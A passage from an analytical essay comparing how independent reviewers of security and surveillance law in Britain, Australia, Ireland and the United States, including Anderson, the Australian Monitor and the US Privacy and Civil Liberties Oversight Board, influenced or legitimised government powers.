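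Suspects therefore faced a harsher restriction but were better protected against being placed under it by mistake. Relocation had sharply divided the parties in earlier years but now caused little argument in Parliament. Even the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had always opposed it, reluctantly accepted Anderson's judgement. This is a clear case of legitimation, because the Home Office would not publish even a redacted version of the report, so the public had to take his word for its contents. Anderson regretted the secrecy, since a reviewer may need to show that his advice was based on evidence and politically neutral.

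He had also negotiated the wording of the narrower definition at a private meeting with the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, so any later review of TPIMs would have required him to assess his own drafting. His last report on them appeared in March 2015, and he never wrote the next one because further one-off reviews took up the time he had planned to spend on it. When he wrote his essay, almost three years had passed without a new report on how ministers were using TPIMs.

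### *A Question of Trust*

The dispute over surveillance law began in April 2014, when the EU's highest court annulled a directive that had required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. In July 2014, May needed Liberal Democrat and Labour support for an emergency law meant to preserve those records. The parties agreed that the law would expire at the end of 2016 and that Anderson would advise on its replacement. May reached him by telephone only minutes before she hoped to tell Parliament that he had accepted.

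His terms of reference covered the whole of investigatory powers, including threats, the capabilities needed to meet them, privacy, technology, transparency and the case for new law. Home Office officials advised him to read them narrowly because Parliament was unlikely to have time for a large bill, but he ignored the advice. He chose a small team with no serving civil servants. It included a retired security official, a human rights barrister and a solicitor who had volunteered after reading of his appointment. He questioned analysts at GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications, and checked their accounts against intelligence reports from the time. He also took evidence in Brussels, Berlin, Ottawa, Washington and Silicon Valley, and let trusted campaigners and barristers read some chapters in draft. He submitted the report the day before the May 2015 election so that nobody could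 accuse him of writing it to suit the winner.

*A Question of Trust* (Anderson, 2015) contains 125 recommendations. Just Security, an American law and policy website, counted 124 because Anderson sent one privately to the Prime Minister. He called the existing law "incomprehensible to all but a tiny band of initiates" and proposed replacing it with a single statute. He wanted judges to authorise warrants, a strong regulator to replace several weaker ones, and the agencies to disclose far more about their work. He did not propose adding any new powers or withdrawing any in use. EDRi observed in *UK: Report of the investigatory powers review* (2015) that many of his recommendations matched the demands of privacy campaigners.

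MI5 and GCHQ were secretly using a 1984 telecommunications law to collect communications records in bulk. Anderson knew this but could not mention it in his report, so readers could not tell how much his acceptance of existing capabilities covered. The government first acknowledged the practice in November 2015, on the day it published its draft surveillance bill.

Most of his recommendations reached the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, but Parliament departed from some important ones.

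| Subject | Anderson's advice in 2015 | The 2016 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants | Judges authorise them instead of ministers | A minister authorises a warrant and a judge must approve it |
| Internet connection records | No detailed proposal until the government has made a compelling case | A new power to make companies keep them |
| Communications data from bulk warrants | Rigorous access procedures that respect human rights | Procedures that Anderson thought might fall short in some cases |

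The government departed most significantly from Anderson's advice on internet connection records, which list the internet services a device has connected to. Anderson had not seen good enough evidence that police needed companies to keep them. The government then published a 26-page case alongside the draft bill and gave parliamentary committees better evidence. His advice therefore forced ministers to justify the power in public, but it did not stop them from creating it. They could meet his procedural condition without his confirmation that the new evidence was compelling.

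### The Bulk Powers Review

Labour wanted a further check on the bill while the House of Commons was considering it in 2016. Ministers agreed terms of reference with the opposition and gave Anderson about three months to examine the operational case for four "bulk" powers. These powers let agencies gather large amounts of data, much of it about people they do not suspect of anything.

| Power | What the agencies could do | Anderson's conclusion |
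|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | Collect communications in large volumes as they travel | Proven case; the source of just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reporting |
| Bulk acquisition | Obtain records of communications, without their content, from phone and internet companies | Proven case; contributed to about 5% of GCHQ's reporting and to MI5's disruption of terrorist operations |
| Bulk equipment interference | Hack devices on a large scale | A distinct case, not yet proven; GCHQ had never used the power |
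| Bulk personal datasets | Keep and search databases mostly about people of no interest to them | Proven case; MI5 and MI6 used them daily |

*Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016) describes how the review team examined some 60 case studies and questioned about 85 intelligence officials. The team watched analysts at work, compared officials' accounts with reports written at the time, and asked whether other methods could have produced the same results. By early July the agencies had spent more than 2,200 staff hours on the review.

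The agencies selected the case studies and presented each as a success. The internal documents the team read were a better test, because managers had written many of them to decide how to spend money, not to persuade Parliament. In one document, GCHQ admitted "shortcomings" in its hacking techniques, and others recorded occasions when hacking had made a target's computer fail. The evidence was thinnest for bulk hacking. GCHQ wanted this power for operations in which nobody could tell in advance how much hacking would intrude on privacy. Anderson had to rely on hypothetical examples and on two real operations in Syria that had not needed a bulk power.

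The word "bulk" also limited what Anderson could examine. His terms of reference covered data that the government collected itself, which excluded internet connection records because companies would hold them. A reviewer with similar terms could miss rules requiring cloud providers to keep customer records, since companies would hold those too. The terms also excluded "thematic" hacking warrants, which could cover as many devices as bulk warrants with fewer restrictions. Anderson pointed this out, but proposing a remedy was outside his brief.

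### Usefulness, necessity and proportionality

Suppose MI5 identifies a bomber by searching the travel records of ten million people. The search was useful if it helped to find him, and necessary, in the sense Anderson tested, if no other method would have worked as well. Whether it was proportionate depends on whether finding him justified holding the records of so many innocent people. An investigator can assess usefulness and alternatives by reading files and questioning analysts, but he can't determine that way how much privacy a country should give up for a given amount of safety.

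The terms of reference left proportionality and safeguards to Parliament. Anderson wrote that he would have resisted being asked to rule on proportionality, because he thought that judgement belonged to Parliament and that his office's reputation depended on conclusions he could show followed from evidence. He avoided calling the powers "necessary" in the report, in case readers took the word to include proportionality. Liberty complained that he had neither tested necessity nor drawn conclusions about it. The complaint is largely unfair, since he considered alternatives to each power and found that, in the great majority of the case studies, the alternatives could not have matched what bulk powers contributed.

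Anderson was right to be cautious. Unlike Hall, who endorsed the Palestine Action ban, he left the final political judgement to politicians, whom voters could remove. But his review therefore did not address the most important objection to the powers, that bulk collection might be incompatible with privacy rights. In March 2016 he had told a parliamentary committee that this issue "dwarfs all others" among the bill's human rights issues. Most MPs then had to weigh the intrusion against benefits they could read about only in summary.

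Press coverage also left out the distinction. Watts (2016) wrote in The Independent article *UK terror-law watchdog has given a green light to powers* that Theresa May, by then Prime Minister, could now move ahead with her plans. Nobody in Parliament challenged Anderson's conclusions. He had considered proposing limits on the powers but decided it was too late in the bill's passage. He recommended only a panel of independent technical experts to advise on new technology and ways of reducing intrusion, which Parliament added to the Act.

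### Consent or disclosure

*UK: Review of Investigatory Powers Bill gives all-clear to mass surveillance* (Johnson, 2016), a World Socialist Web Site article, called the review a cover for an expansion of state power. Liberty objected more specifically that security clearance could take six months, much longer than the review. Anderson therefore had to choose people who already had clearance, many of whom had ties to the state. His technical expert had been a director at GCHQ, but an outsider would have struggled to question GCHQ about secret systems. The team also included a barrister who had represented the interests of suspects in secret hearings and was used to challenging intelligence evidence.

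The two powers Anderson treated most cautiously are better evidence for the critics. He had asked for a compelling case to be made before any proposal on internet connection records, and he urged "very considerable caution" over bulk hacking, but both powers became law. Ministers apparently did not need his full endorsement, as long as he did not oppose a power outright.

Anderson's defenders can point to disclosure, judicial approval of warrants and a stronger regulator. He argued that secrecy had fed mistrust since 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked details of American and British surveillance. After the government published more about its powers, serious critics could discuss particular powers and safeguards. *David Anderson publishes his Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), by the anti-surveillance campaign group Big Brother Watch, described his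 second report as the most detailed examination of the bulk powers. The government published that report without redactions.

Judicial approval of warrants is the best evidence that the review restrained ministers. When Anderson's *A Question of Trust* came out, Downing Street hinted that the Prime Minister would reject judicial warrants, according to Benton's *UK intelligence agencies should keep mass surveillance powers, report says*. Ministers then accepted that a judge should have to approve warrants, although they kept their own role in approving them. Others also contributed to this change. A panel at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, included former intelligence chiefs and had proposed the combined approval by minister and judge that the government adopted. Court cases had also exposed weaknesses in the old law, and the expiry date at the end of 2016 meant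 that ministers could not set the subject aside.

The Act therefore made surveillance more open and harder to abuse without reducing what the agencies could collect. Critics who objected to collection itself had good reason to feel that the reviews had entrenched it. Anderson rejected the label "mass surveillance" because the law limited which data officials could look at, but this does not address the objection to the state holding the data at all.

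### The Counter-Extremism Bill

In mid-2015 the Home Office showed Anderson a draft Counter-Extremism Bill, in his words "no doubt hoping for my public approval". The bill would have created coercive orders against poorly defined "extremist activity". His remit did not cover counter-extremism, but the orders resembled the terrorism restrictions he reviewed. He set out his concerns in a private letter in August, and his next annual report listed 15 questions for MPs to ask if such a bill appeared. He later said no document had alarmed him more in his six years as reviewer.

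The government announced the bill in two successive Queen's Speeches, which set out its plans for legislation, but never published it. After the 2017 election, ministers planned a Counter-Extremism Commission instead. Anderson was relieved but claimed no particular credit, because he thought others who had seen the draft had probably reacted similarly. The bill is only a possible case of restraint. The Queen's Speeches show that the government had a real plan, and it retreated after Anderson objected, but his account does not establish why. The case might be much better known if he had made his strongest objections publicly, though the Home Office might then have been less willing to show him future drafts.

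## Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor

Hall and Anderson saw secret files because officials chose to show them, and ministers controlled when the public could read most of their reports. Australia's Parliament tried to correct both weaknesses in 2010, when it created the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), its version of the British office. Parliament had passed dozens of counter-terrorism laws since the attacks of September 2001 without giving anyone the permanent job of reviewing them. In *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Bill 2010*, a speech he gave as a Labor backbencher, Dreyfus (2010) hoped for debate "slightly outside the atmosphere of partisan political debate".

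### The Monitor's duties and powers

Under section 6 of the *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010*, the Monitor reviews how counter-terrorism and national security laws operate and how effective they are. The Monitor also considers whether each law protects individual rights, "remains proportionate" to the threat and "remains necessary". The Monitor has to take a view on proportionality, which Anderson left to Parliament when he reviewed Britain's bulk powers.

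The last function in section 6 is an unusually direct test for scope creep, requiring the Monitor to assess whether these laws are "being used for matters unrelated to terrorism and national security". A British reviewer with the same duty would have had to ask why prosecutors used a terrorism offence against Axel Rudakubana, the Southport murderer. Daniel Khalife's conviction would pass the test, because spying for Iran is a matter of national security.

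The test is much weaker when Parliament itself expands a power. If Parliament amends a terrorism law to cover espionage, officials who use it against spies are still protecting national security, so the Monitor has nothing to report under this function. Section 29, which lists what the annual report must cover, also omits the test. A Monitor could therefore apply the test every year without having to publish the result.

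The 2010 Act listed the main laws within the Monitor's remit. In December 2025, the *Strengthening Oversight of the National Intelligence Community Act 2025* amended that Act. A notice from the Parliament of Australia (2025) described the bill as broadening the Monitor's power to start reviews across federal national security law. A wider remit helps when ministers copy a power from one security law into another, but it may not help when they copy it into ordinary law, as happened with the British immigration offences that worried Hall.

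The Monitor can summon anyone to a hearing, question them under oath and demand documents. People who refuse without a reasonable excuse face up to six months in prison, though they need not incriminate themselves. Those who comply do not break secrecy laws by doing so. Hearings are public unless the Monitor decides otherwise or a witness is disclosing sensitive operational details. The Monitor's website lists private hearings with a federal crime agency in July 2024 and another in March 2025. Because these powers apply to companies as well as officials, a reviewer of AI rules with similar powers could obtain records from a cloud provider without asking a minister for help.

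The Monitor, not a minister, prepares the version of a report that leaves out secret material. The 2010 Act gave the Prime Minister 15 sitting days to present it to Parliament, which can take months because of Parliament's long breaks. A report from December 2012 reached Parliament only in May 2013. The government now has 30 days, according to INSLM's *Defining terrorism*, and usually takes most of them. That is still far shorter than the wait for Hall's reports in Britain. But the 2010 Act does not require a response to the Monitor's recommendations.

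### What happened to Bret Walker's recommendations

Bret Walker, a barrister, was the first Monitor, from April 2011 to April 2014. In his December 2012 report, he recommended abolishing three powers that Parliament had created after 2001. Control orders let a court impose curfews, tracking devices and other restrictions on people who might never have been convicted of anything. Preventative detention let police hold a person without charge to stop an attack or preserve evidence. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic intelligence agency, could obtain one type of warrant to question people and another to detain them for questioning for up to a week.

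| Power | Use by the end of 2012 | Walker's advice | What Parliament did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control orders | Two | Repeal, and consider a substitute for convicted terrorists who remain dangerous | Widened the grounds in 2014 and lowered the minimum age from 16 to 14 in 2016 |
| Preventative detention (federal) | None | Repeal | Renewed it in 2014 |
| ASIO questioning warrants | 16 | Keep, with changes | Extended them to espionage and foreign interference in 2020 |
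| ASIO detention warrants | None | Repeal | Renewed them in 2014 and repealed them in 2020 |

Blackbourn (2017) counted 82 recommendations in Walker's reports and found that neither the Labor government nor the Coalition government that followed had responded to them. Dreyfus, who had welcomed the Monitor's creation, was Attorney-General for part of 2013, so he could have responded.

In March 2014 the Coalition government introduced a bill to abolish the office, presenting this as a way to cut red tape because other bodies also oversaw the security agencies. None of those bodies had the job of assessing whether the laws themselves were necessary. Walker left the next month and ministers did not replace him. They dropped the bill mid-year, while preparing new laws on Australians joining Islamic State. They had probably realised that abolishing the reviewer would make it harder to win support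 for new powers. The government therefore seems to have found the office more useful when seeking new powers than when considering whether to give any up.

The post stayed empty until December 2014. Meanwhile, Parliament passed two major security laws, one of which extended all three powers that Walker had wanted to abolish. The same law let ministers suspend passports at short notice, which Walker had suggested in his final report. Parliament later adopted something like his proposed substitute for control orders, allowing courts to detain or supervise convicted terrorists after their sentences, but it kept control orders as well.

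Parliament did eventually take his advice on ASIO's detention warrants, repealing them in 2020 after a parliamentary committee and the next Monitor, Roger Gyles, had also recommended repeal. This restrained ASIO, but it came eight years after Walker's report and removed a power that ASIO had never used. The 2020 law also let ASIO question people about more subjects and, in some cases, question children as young as 14.

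Sunset clauses did not provide much of a check either. Hawke, in *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 2) 2025*, listed six occasions from 2006 to 2025 when Parliament had extended the questioning powers. The bill would make those powers permanent and add new subjects. Wallace, an opposition MP, also spoke on the bill, in *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 2) 2025*, and took ASIO's use of only about 20 questioning warrants in more than two decades as a sign of care. That is plausible, but such rare use is also a reason to ask whether ASIO needs the powers permanently.

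### Journalists and secret operations

Gyles was more successful with a newer offence. One of the laws Parliament passed while the office was empty added section 35P to ASIO's governing Act, making it a crime to disclose information about a "special intelligence operation". Participants in these operations have immunity for some acts that would otherwise be illegal. A journalist could face five years in prison even if the disclosure harmed nobody.

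After media companies protested, the government asked Gyles to review the offence. He found it was not justified and did not adequately protect outsiders such as journalists, according to the summary in APO's *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (Australia)*. In 2016 Parliament amended the offence to treat outsiders differently from officials. An outsider now commits the basic offence only if the disclosure endangers someone or damages an operation.

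The media campaign deserves some of the credit, and may be why the review took place. But the amendment followed the distinction Gyles had recommended, and no court had forced the government to act. The case resembles Anderson's work on port examinations more than Walker's on control orders. Gyles proposed making an offence fairer, which ministers could accept more easily than losing an entire power.

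### Covert cyber powers

In 2021 Parliament gave the Australian Federal Police and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission, a federal agency that studies organised crime, three new powers to investigate people online. *Australia's surveillance framework*, a summary by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, describes warrants to disrupt crime by changing or deleting data, and warrants to collect intelligence about a "criminal network of individuals". The agencies can also take over a person's online account. All three powers were due to lapse in September 2026.

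Jake Blight, the Monitor since 2023, gave the government his review of the powers in July 2025. He thought most were worth keeping, but only if Parliament changed how the agencies obtained warrants. Members of an administrative tribunal, not judges, had issued every warrant he examined, which he called "inappropriate and unsustainable" in the Monitor's *Cyber-power safeguards not fit for purpose*. He wanted retired judges to decide whether to issue warrants, with independent technical advice and a "public interest monitor" to make submissions on matters the agencies might not raise. He also objected to the term "criminal network of individuals", which he said wrongly implies that everyone using the same electronic service is a suspect.

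In its response, the Australian Government (2025) agreed to four of his 21 recommendations, agreed to two in part and "noted" the other 15.

| Blight's recommendation | Government response |
|---|---|
| Keep the powers if the warrant system improves, but withdraw data disruption from the Criminal Intelligence Commission | Agreed |
| Allow network warrants to last six months, with the same improvements and regular reporting | Agreed |
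| Use retired judges, public interest monitors and technical advisers | Noted |
| Limit warrants to offences carrying at least five years in prison | Noted |
| Allow disclosure of network-warrant material that might help clear a defendant | Agreed; in force since November 2025 |

The government accepted Blight's support for the powers but postponed the conditions he had attached. The opening paragraphs of its response cited his finding that there was a "strong case" for keeping the powers, so the review helped to legitimise them. The government had a reasonable argument for delay, because the same tribunal members issue other surveillance warrants and Blight had acknowledged that a separate body for a small number of cyber warrants would be impractical. But it referred the safeguards to a wider reform of surveillance law that it had begun in 2020 and originally expected to take two years.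 It also promised to postpone the sunset date, which weakened the pressure to finish the reform.

The new disclosure rule is an achievement, and it took effect within four months of the report. The decision to withdraw data disruption from the Criminal Intelligence Commission also narrows the powers, although the government had already reached a similar view after a separate 2024 review of the agency.

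### The definition of terrorism after Bondi

On 14 December 2025 gunmen attacked a Hanukkah festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. In January 2026 Parliament passed stricter gun laws and a law that let the government ban hate groups. The attack does not explain the government's weak response to Blight's cyber report, because the response was dated November 2025, though the government did not present it to Parliament until February. The attack had more influence on the debate over his next report.

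That report concerned the legal definition of a terrorist act. Parliament has not changed the definition since 2002, but it has greatly increased the number of powers and offences that depend on it. Compute rules could expand in the same way if legislators kept attaching new duties to an unchanged threshold.

Blight held public hearings in March 2026 and delivered the report on 20 October, and the government published it the next month. He recommended removing the word "religious" from the list of terrorist causes and treating religion as part of a broadly defined "ideology", which need not be coherent. In his view, naming religion gives groups such as Islamic State false credibility and stigmatises religious communities. He also found that prosecutors won convictions in 84% of cases involving Islamic State violence but only 50% of those involving racist, nationalist and other ideologies,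 according to HeadTopics' *Security monitor urges new terror definition to cover modern extremist ideologies*. Blight attributed part of the gap to the lack of a clear definition of ideology, so his proposal was partly meant to make convictions easier.

ASIO wanted to keep the existing definition. It had told Blight that 13 of the 16 terrorist attacks in Australia since 2014 were religiously motivated, and warned that obscuring such motives could make attacks harder to prevent. A leading Jewish organisation also objected, as HeadTopics' *Jewish body warns against removing religion from terrorism definition* reported shortly before the anniversary of the Bondi attack. The Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, promised to consider the report closely, but her department had supported the existing definition.

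The government had been much quicker to accept advice from the royal commission on antisemitism, the public inquiry it set up after the attack. By May 2026 it had promised to implement all 14 of the commission's interim recommendations (The Nightly, *Australia appoints full-time Counter-Terrorism Coordinator as part of anti-Semitism Royal Commission response*, 2026). Ministers described the work as better crisis coordination, information sharing and readiness, which security agencies can accept more easily than limits on their powers.

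Blight's three-year term was due to end in late November 2026. The government advertised the post in August in the National Indigenous Times (*Independent National Security Legislation Monitor*). He was apparently still in office in early December, when *Security Watchdog Wants Religion Removed From Australia's Definition of Terrorism*, a Caldron Pool opinion article about his speech to the National Press Club, called him the Monitor.

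### Did stronger legal powers produce more restraint?

The Australian monitor's powers led to faster publication and more secure access to evidence, but there is little sign that they led to more restraint. Parliament renewed every power Walker wanted to abolish, even though he could compel evidence, while most of what Anderson had questioned in the port power changed, even though he could not compel anyone to answer him. Walker was asking for more than Anderson was, so the comparison makes the British office look more effective than it was. It still suggests that a lack of access to evidence was not the main obstacle to restraint, because ministers could read Walker's conclusions and do nothing.

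Staffing may also have held the early Monitors back. The 2010 Act made the job part-time and contained no provision for staff. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Independent National Security Legislation Monitor Act 2010* (2025), the current version, has sections on staff and independence, and requires the government to fill a vacancy as soon as practicable. Blight is the first full-time Monitor. His influence on the terrorism definition and the cyber warrants will be a fairer test of the office than Walker's three years, but the government has yet to decide on most of his proposals.

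Australia also has no national bill of rights. Its High Court can strike down laws that breach the constitution, but it upheld control orders in 2007. It cannot annul a federal law just because the law violates privacy. Carlile's complaints about stop and search had most effect through the European Court of Human Rights. Walker went further than Carlile by calling for repeal, but no Australian court could use his findings in the same way. The Monitor might have achieved more with the same powers in a country where judges could enforce rights such as privacy.

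### Ireland's Independent Examiner

Ireland created an Independent Examiner of Security Legislation under a 2024 Act, and Hall named the office and the Australian Monitor among his international counterparts. The first Examiner is George Birmingham, a former president of Ireland's Court of Appeal. He reviews whether security laws remain necessary and contain enough human rights safeguards, and reports to the Taoiseach (prime minister). Unlike Australia, Ireland has a constitutional list of rights that courts can enforce, and people there can take cases to the European Court of Human Rights. The office is too new to have a record comparable to the British or Australian ones.

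## The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The United States gave the job of reviewing security law to a board, while Britain, Australia and Ireland each gave it to one person. The board's members come from both parties, which should make its findings harder to dismiss as partisan. But it needs enough members to act, and the President and the Senate control how many it has.

### A board that often cannot act

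The 9/11 Commission proposed the board, and Congress created it in 2004 within the Executive Office of the President. Members served at the President's pleasure. In 2007, White House officials heavily edited one of the board's reports to Congress, and a member, Lanny Davis, resigned. Later that year, Congress made the board an independent agency, gave its members six-year terms and removed the statutory language that said they served at the President's pleasure.

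The rebuilt board has five members, three of whom make a quorum, and only the chair works full time. The President must consult the other party's leaders in Congress before choosing a member from outside his own party. Members and their staff can read classified court orders and intelligence reports and question the officials who run a programme, but they cannot stop the programme or make an agency change it. David Cameron's government promised Britain a similar board in 2014 but never set one up.

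The board has lost its quorum repeatedly.

| Period without a quorum | Reason |
|---|---|
| January 2008 to August 2012 | The old members' terms ended, and the President and Senate had not filled the rebuilt board |
| January 2017 to October 2018 | Members left and the President and Senate did not replace them |
| Mid-2021 to February 2022 | The same |
| Since January 2025 | President Trump removed three members |

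By December 2026 the board had apparently spent almost nine of its nearly 19 years as an independent agency without a quorum. The longest gap probably did the most harm, because the board had no members in July 2008, when Congress enacted Section 702, the surveillance law that later took up much of the board's time.

### Bulk telephone records

In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of a large share of the phone calls made in the United States. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. Analysts could start from a suspicious number and look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every phone had 100 contacts, one suspicious number could lead to a million others.

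The board investigated at the request of President Obama and members of Congress, and reported in January 2014. Three of its five members concluded that the programme was unlawful. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The majority objected that the phone records had no connection to any particular investigation when the government collected them, and that the word "relevant" set no limit if it covered nearly every record. Phone companies also had to hand over new records every day, which the statute did not provide for. They sent the records to the NSA, although Congress had given the power to obtain them to the FBI.

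The board also tested whether the programme worked. Its staff examined about a dozen cases that the government had presented as successes. The majority found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In most cases, the records confirmed what officials already knew or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. They arguably identified an unknown suspect in only one case, that of a man in San Diego who sent money to a Somali militant group. He was not planning an attack, and the majority thought the FBI might have found him without the records.

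The two Republicans, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from the legal conclusion and from the recommendation to end the programme. They considered the government's reading of the law reasonable because judges had repeatedly approved it. They also thought the majority's test of usefulness was too narrow, since quickly ruling out an American connection lets investigators concentrate on real leads. This is a fair point about emergencies, but a weak reason to keep records of a whole population's calls for five years when investigators could ask phone companies about particular numbers. Both dissenters agreed that the NSA should keep records for less time and follow the chain of calls from a suspicious number for one fewer step.

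Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215 in the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015. Phone companies would now keep the records, and the government would need a court order for those connected to a specific search term. This was restraint, but the board was only one of its causes:

- Snowden's leak came first, and without it the board could not have debated the programme in public.
- In December 2013 a panel appointed by Obama found that the programme had not been essential to preventing attacks.
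- Obama promised to end the government's storage of the records six days before the board's report came out, although members had already briefed him on their conclusions.
- In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme.
- Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so Congress had to vote on something.

The board's most important contribution was its finding, made with full access to the secret files, that there were almost no cases in which the programme had mattered. Judges ruled only on whether the programme was lawful, and Congress could have responded by authorising it more clearly. The board's finding made that harder to justify. The NSA still continued collecting for 22 months after the report.

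The board later applied the same test to the replacement system. In 2020 the board disclosed that this system had cost $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation. The NSA had shut the system down the year before, so the board explained the decision but did not cause it.

### Three reports on Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the general rules each year but not individual targets. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to an American, the government collects that message too. Officials can then search the stored messages by an American's name or email address without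 a warrant. Most of the dispute over Section 702 is about these searches.

| | July 2014 | September 2023 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supported the report | All five members on the main findings | Three members, with two dissenting | Staff, with one member in office and no board vote |
| Value of Section 702 | Considerable | Considerable, but with little evidence for the FBI's searches about Americans | One of the country's most valuable intelligence tools |
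| Searches about Americans | Stricter FBI rules; two members also wanted court approval | Court approval, with exceptions such as emergencies | No call for court approval; concern that agents may search too little |

The 2014 board judged Section 702 much more favourably than the phone records programme. In about 30 of the cases it examined, information from Section 702 had alerted the government to previously unknown terrorists or plots. Members thought the core of the programme was lawful, but that collecting and searching Americans' messages brought it close to the constitutional limit. The three members who had condemned the phone records programme largely endorsed this one within six months, which is good evidence that they judged each programme on its facts.

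By 2023 the FBI's conduct had changed the debate. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions*, the FBI had admitted improperly searching for people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot and for people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020. Three board members asked Congress to require the surveillance court's approval for searches about Americans. Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, the two members Republicans had selected, argued that this would cripple the part of the programme most useful against attacks inside the country.

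Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in April 2024 without requiring court approval for searches for Americans, the change the board's majority wanted most. An amendment to add a warrant requirement failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The law did include other safeguards, many of which the FBI had already introduced. It required agents to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American, and Justice Department lawyers to audit every such search. The board's majority probably strengthened the case for reform.

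The same law also widened the programme. It allowed collection on the international drug trade, required procedures for checking foreign travellers against the data, and expanded the definition of the companies that must help. Press reports suggested that the new definition was aimed at data centres. Officials promised to use it narrowly, and the Board's staff recorded the government's assurance that it had kept this promise in the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). This scope creep happened openly, through legislation, and the limit on it depends largely on officials' restraint.

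The staff published that report on 2 April 2026, 18 days before Section 702 was due to expire. The board still had a quorum when it approved the project in December 2024, and an October 2024 policy allowed staff to publish without one. By 2026 the only member left was Williams, one of the two dissenters of 2023, so nobody remained to write a dissent from the other side. A lobbyist for the American Civil Liberties Union told Nextgov that nobody should take the report seriously.

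That judgement is too harsh on the report's account of the FBI's compliance. The staff found that 98.5% of the FBI's searches about Americans from April to November 2024 followed the rules, and the surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general had also seen improvement. The report makes a weaker case for the programme's value. Its leading statistic is that 63% of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained information from Section 702. This shows how much the agencies rely on the programme, but not how often it changed an outcome, which is what the board had asked about phone records in 2014.

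### What the FBI search counts show

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes a yearly count of FBI searches about Americans. At first the FBI counted every search, including repeats. It later began counting each search term once and recalculated some earlier years to allow comparison.

| Reporting year | Every search counted | Each search term counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Fewer than 1,324,057 | 852,894 |
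| 2021 | Fewer than 3,394,053 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 204,090 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | | 57,094 |
| 2024 | | 5,518 |
| 2025 | | 7,413 |

Comparing the old count for 2021 with the new count for 2022 exaggerates the fall, but it was very large by either method. Part of the fall occurred because the 2021 count included about 1.9 million search terms that the FBI ran to find possible victims of foreign hackers targeting critical infrastructure. The FBI also changed its computer system so that agents had to choose to search Section 702 data, which had previously been included by default. Most of the fall came before the board's 2023 report and the 2024 law. The law is a better explanation for the 90% drop between 2023 and 2024.

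The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board interpreted the decline in two ways. They thought the new rules were deterring unnecessary searches, as Congress wanted. But government officials had also told them that some agents avoided searches because of the paperwork, because they were tired of audits or because a mistake could damage their careers. An agent who skips a justified search for these reasons might miss a threat.

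Both interpretations could be right. Suppose an agent who used to run 100 searches now runs ten. If the missing 90 were idle checks on people with no link to a foreign target, the new rules have prevented needless intrusions without harming security. If five of them would have identified an American whom hackers were about to attack, the rules have weakened security. The yearly total is the same in both cases, so a reviewer would have to sample investigations in which agents could have searched but did not, and ask what they would have found. The security concern also relies on what agencies said about the burden of their own audits, and they have an obvious interest in lighter ones.

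The total can also hide growth in the searches that matter most for civil liberties. It was lower in 2025 than in 2023, but the FBI's "sensitive" searches, which concern political, religious or media organisations and prominent people in them, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. Some of the increase may be legitimate, since foreign governments target politicians and journalists, but it is a much better reason to investigate than the 34% overall rise that year.

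The official totals also depend on what the FBI counts as a search. Agents had been able to filter the results of an earlier search in the FBI's main database. The staff considered the privacy risk minimal because the filtered results usually overlapped heavily with results the agent already had. But if agents used the filter to pick out one American's messages and the FBI did not log it as a new search, the totals were too low. A reviewer of any reporting rule should settle such definitions before relying on a trend.

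### The removals and the courts

In January 2025 the White House ordered the board's three Democratic-selected members to resign by 23 January or be fired, according to the advocacy group Public Knowledge. President Trump then removed all three, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, without accusing them of wrongdoing. Franklin was due to leave that month anyway, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. Removing Felten and LeBlanc left the board without the quorum they would have formed with Williams.

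The two men sued. The statute does not mention removal, so they had to show that Congress had meant to protect them from it. Their *Complaint* (2025) argued that members could not advise Congress candidly if criticising the executive might cost them their jobs. In May 2025 a district judge held that the President could remove them only for cause and ordered that they be reinstated. The government appealed, and in July the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

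The Supreme Court then changed the law governing such cases in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026. It upheld the President's removal of a Federal Trade Commission member and overruled most of a 1935 precedent that had protected independent agencies. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) reports that the Court left one possible exception, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". The L.A. Times' *Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the Court treated the Federal Reserve separately because of the country's tradition of protecting central banking from politics.

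The board has a better claim to the exception than most agencies because it does not issue regulations, decide disputes or punish anyone. The National Labor Relations Board, by contrast, decides cases between employers and workers, and in October the Supreme Court refused to hear a removed member's challenge. The privacy board's lack of power over surveillance programmes may therefore be its best protection against the President. But the government can reply that the board sits in the executive branch and advises the President, and that he should be able to choose his own advisers.

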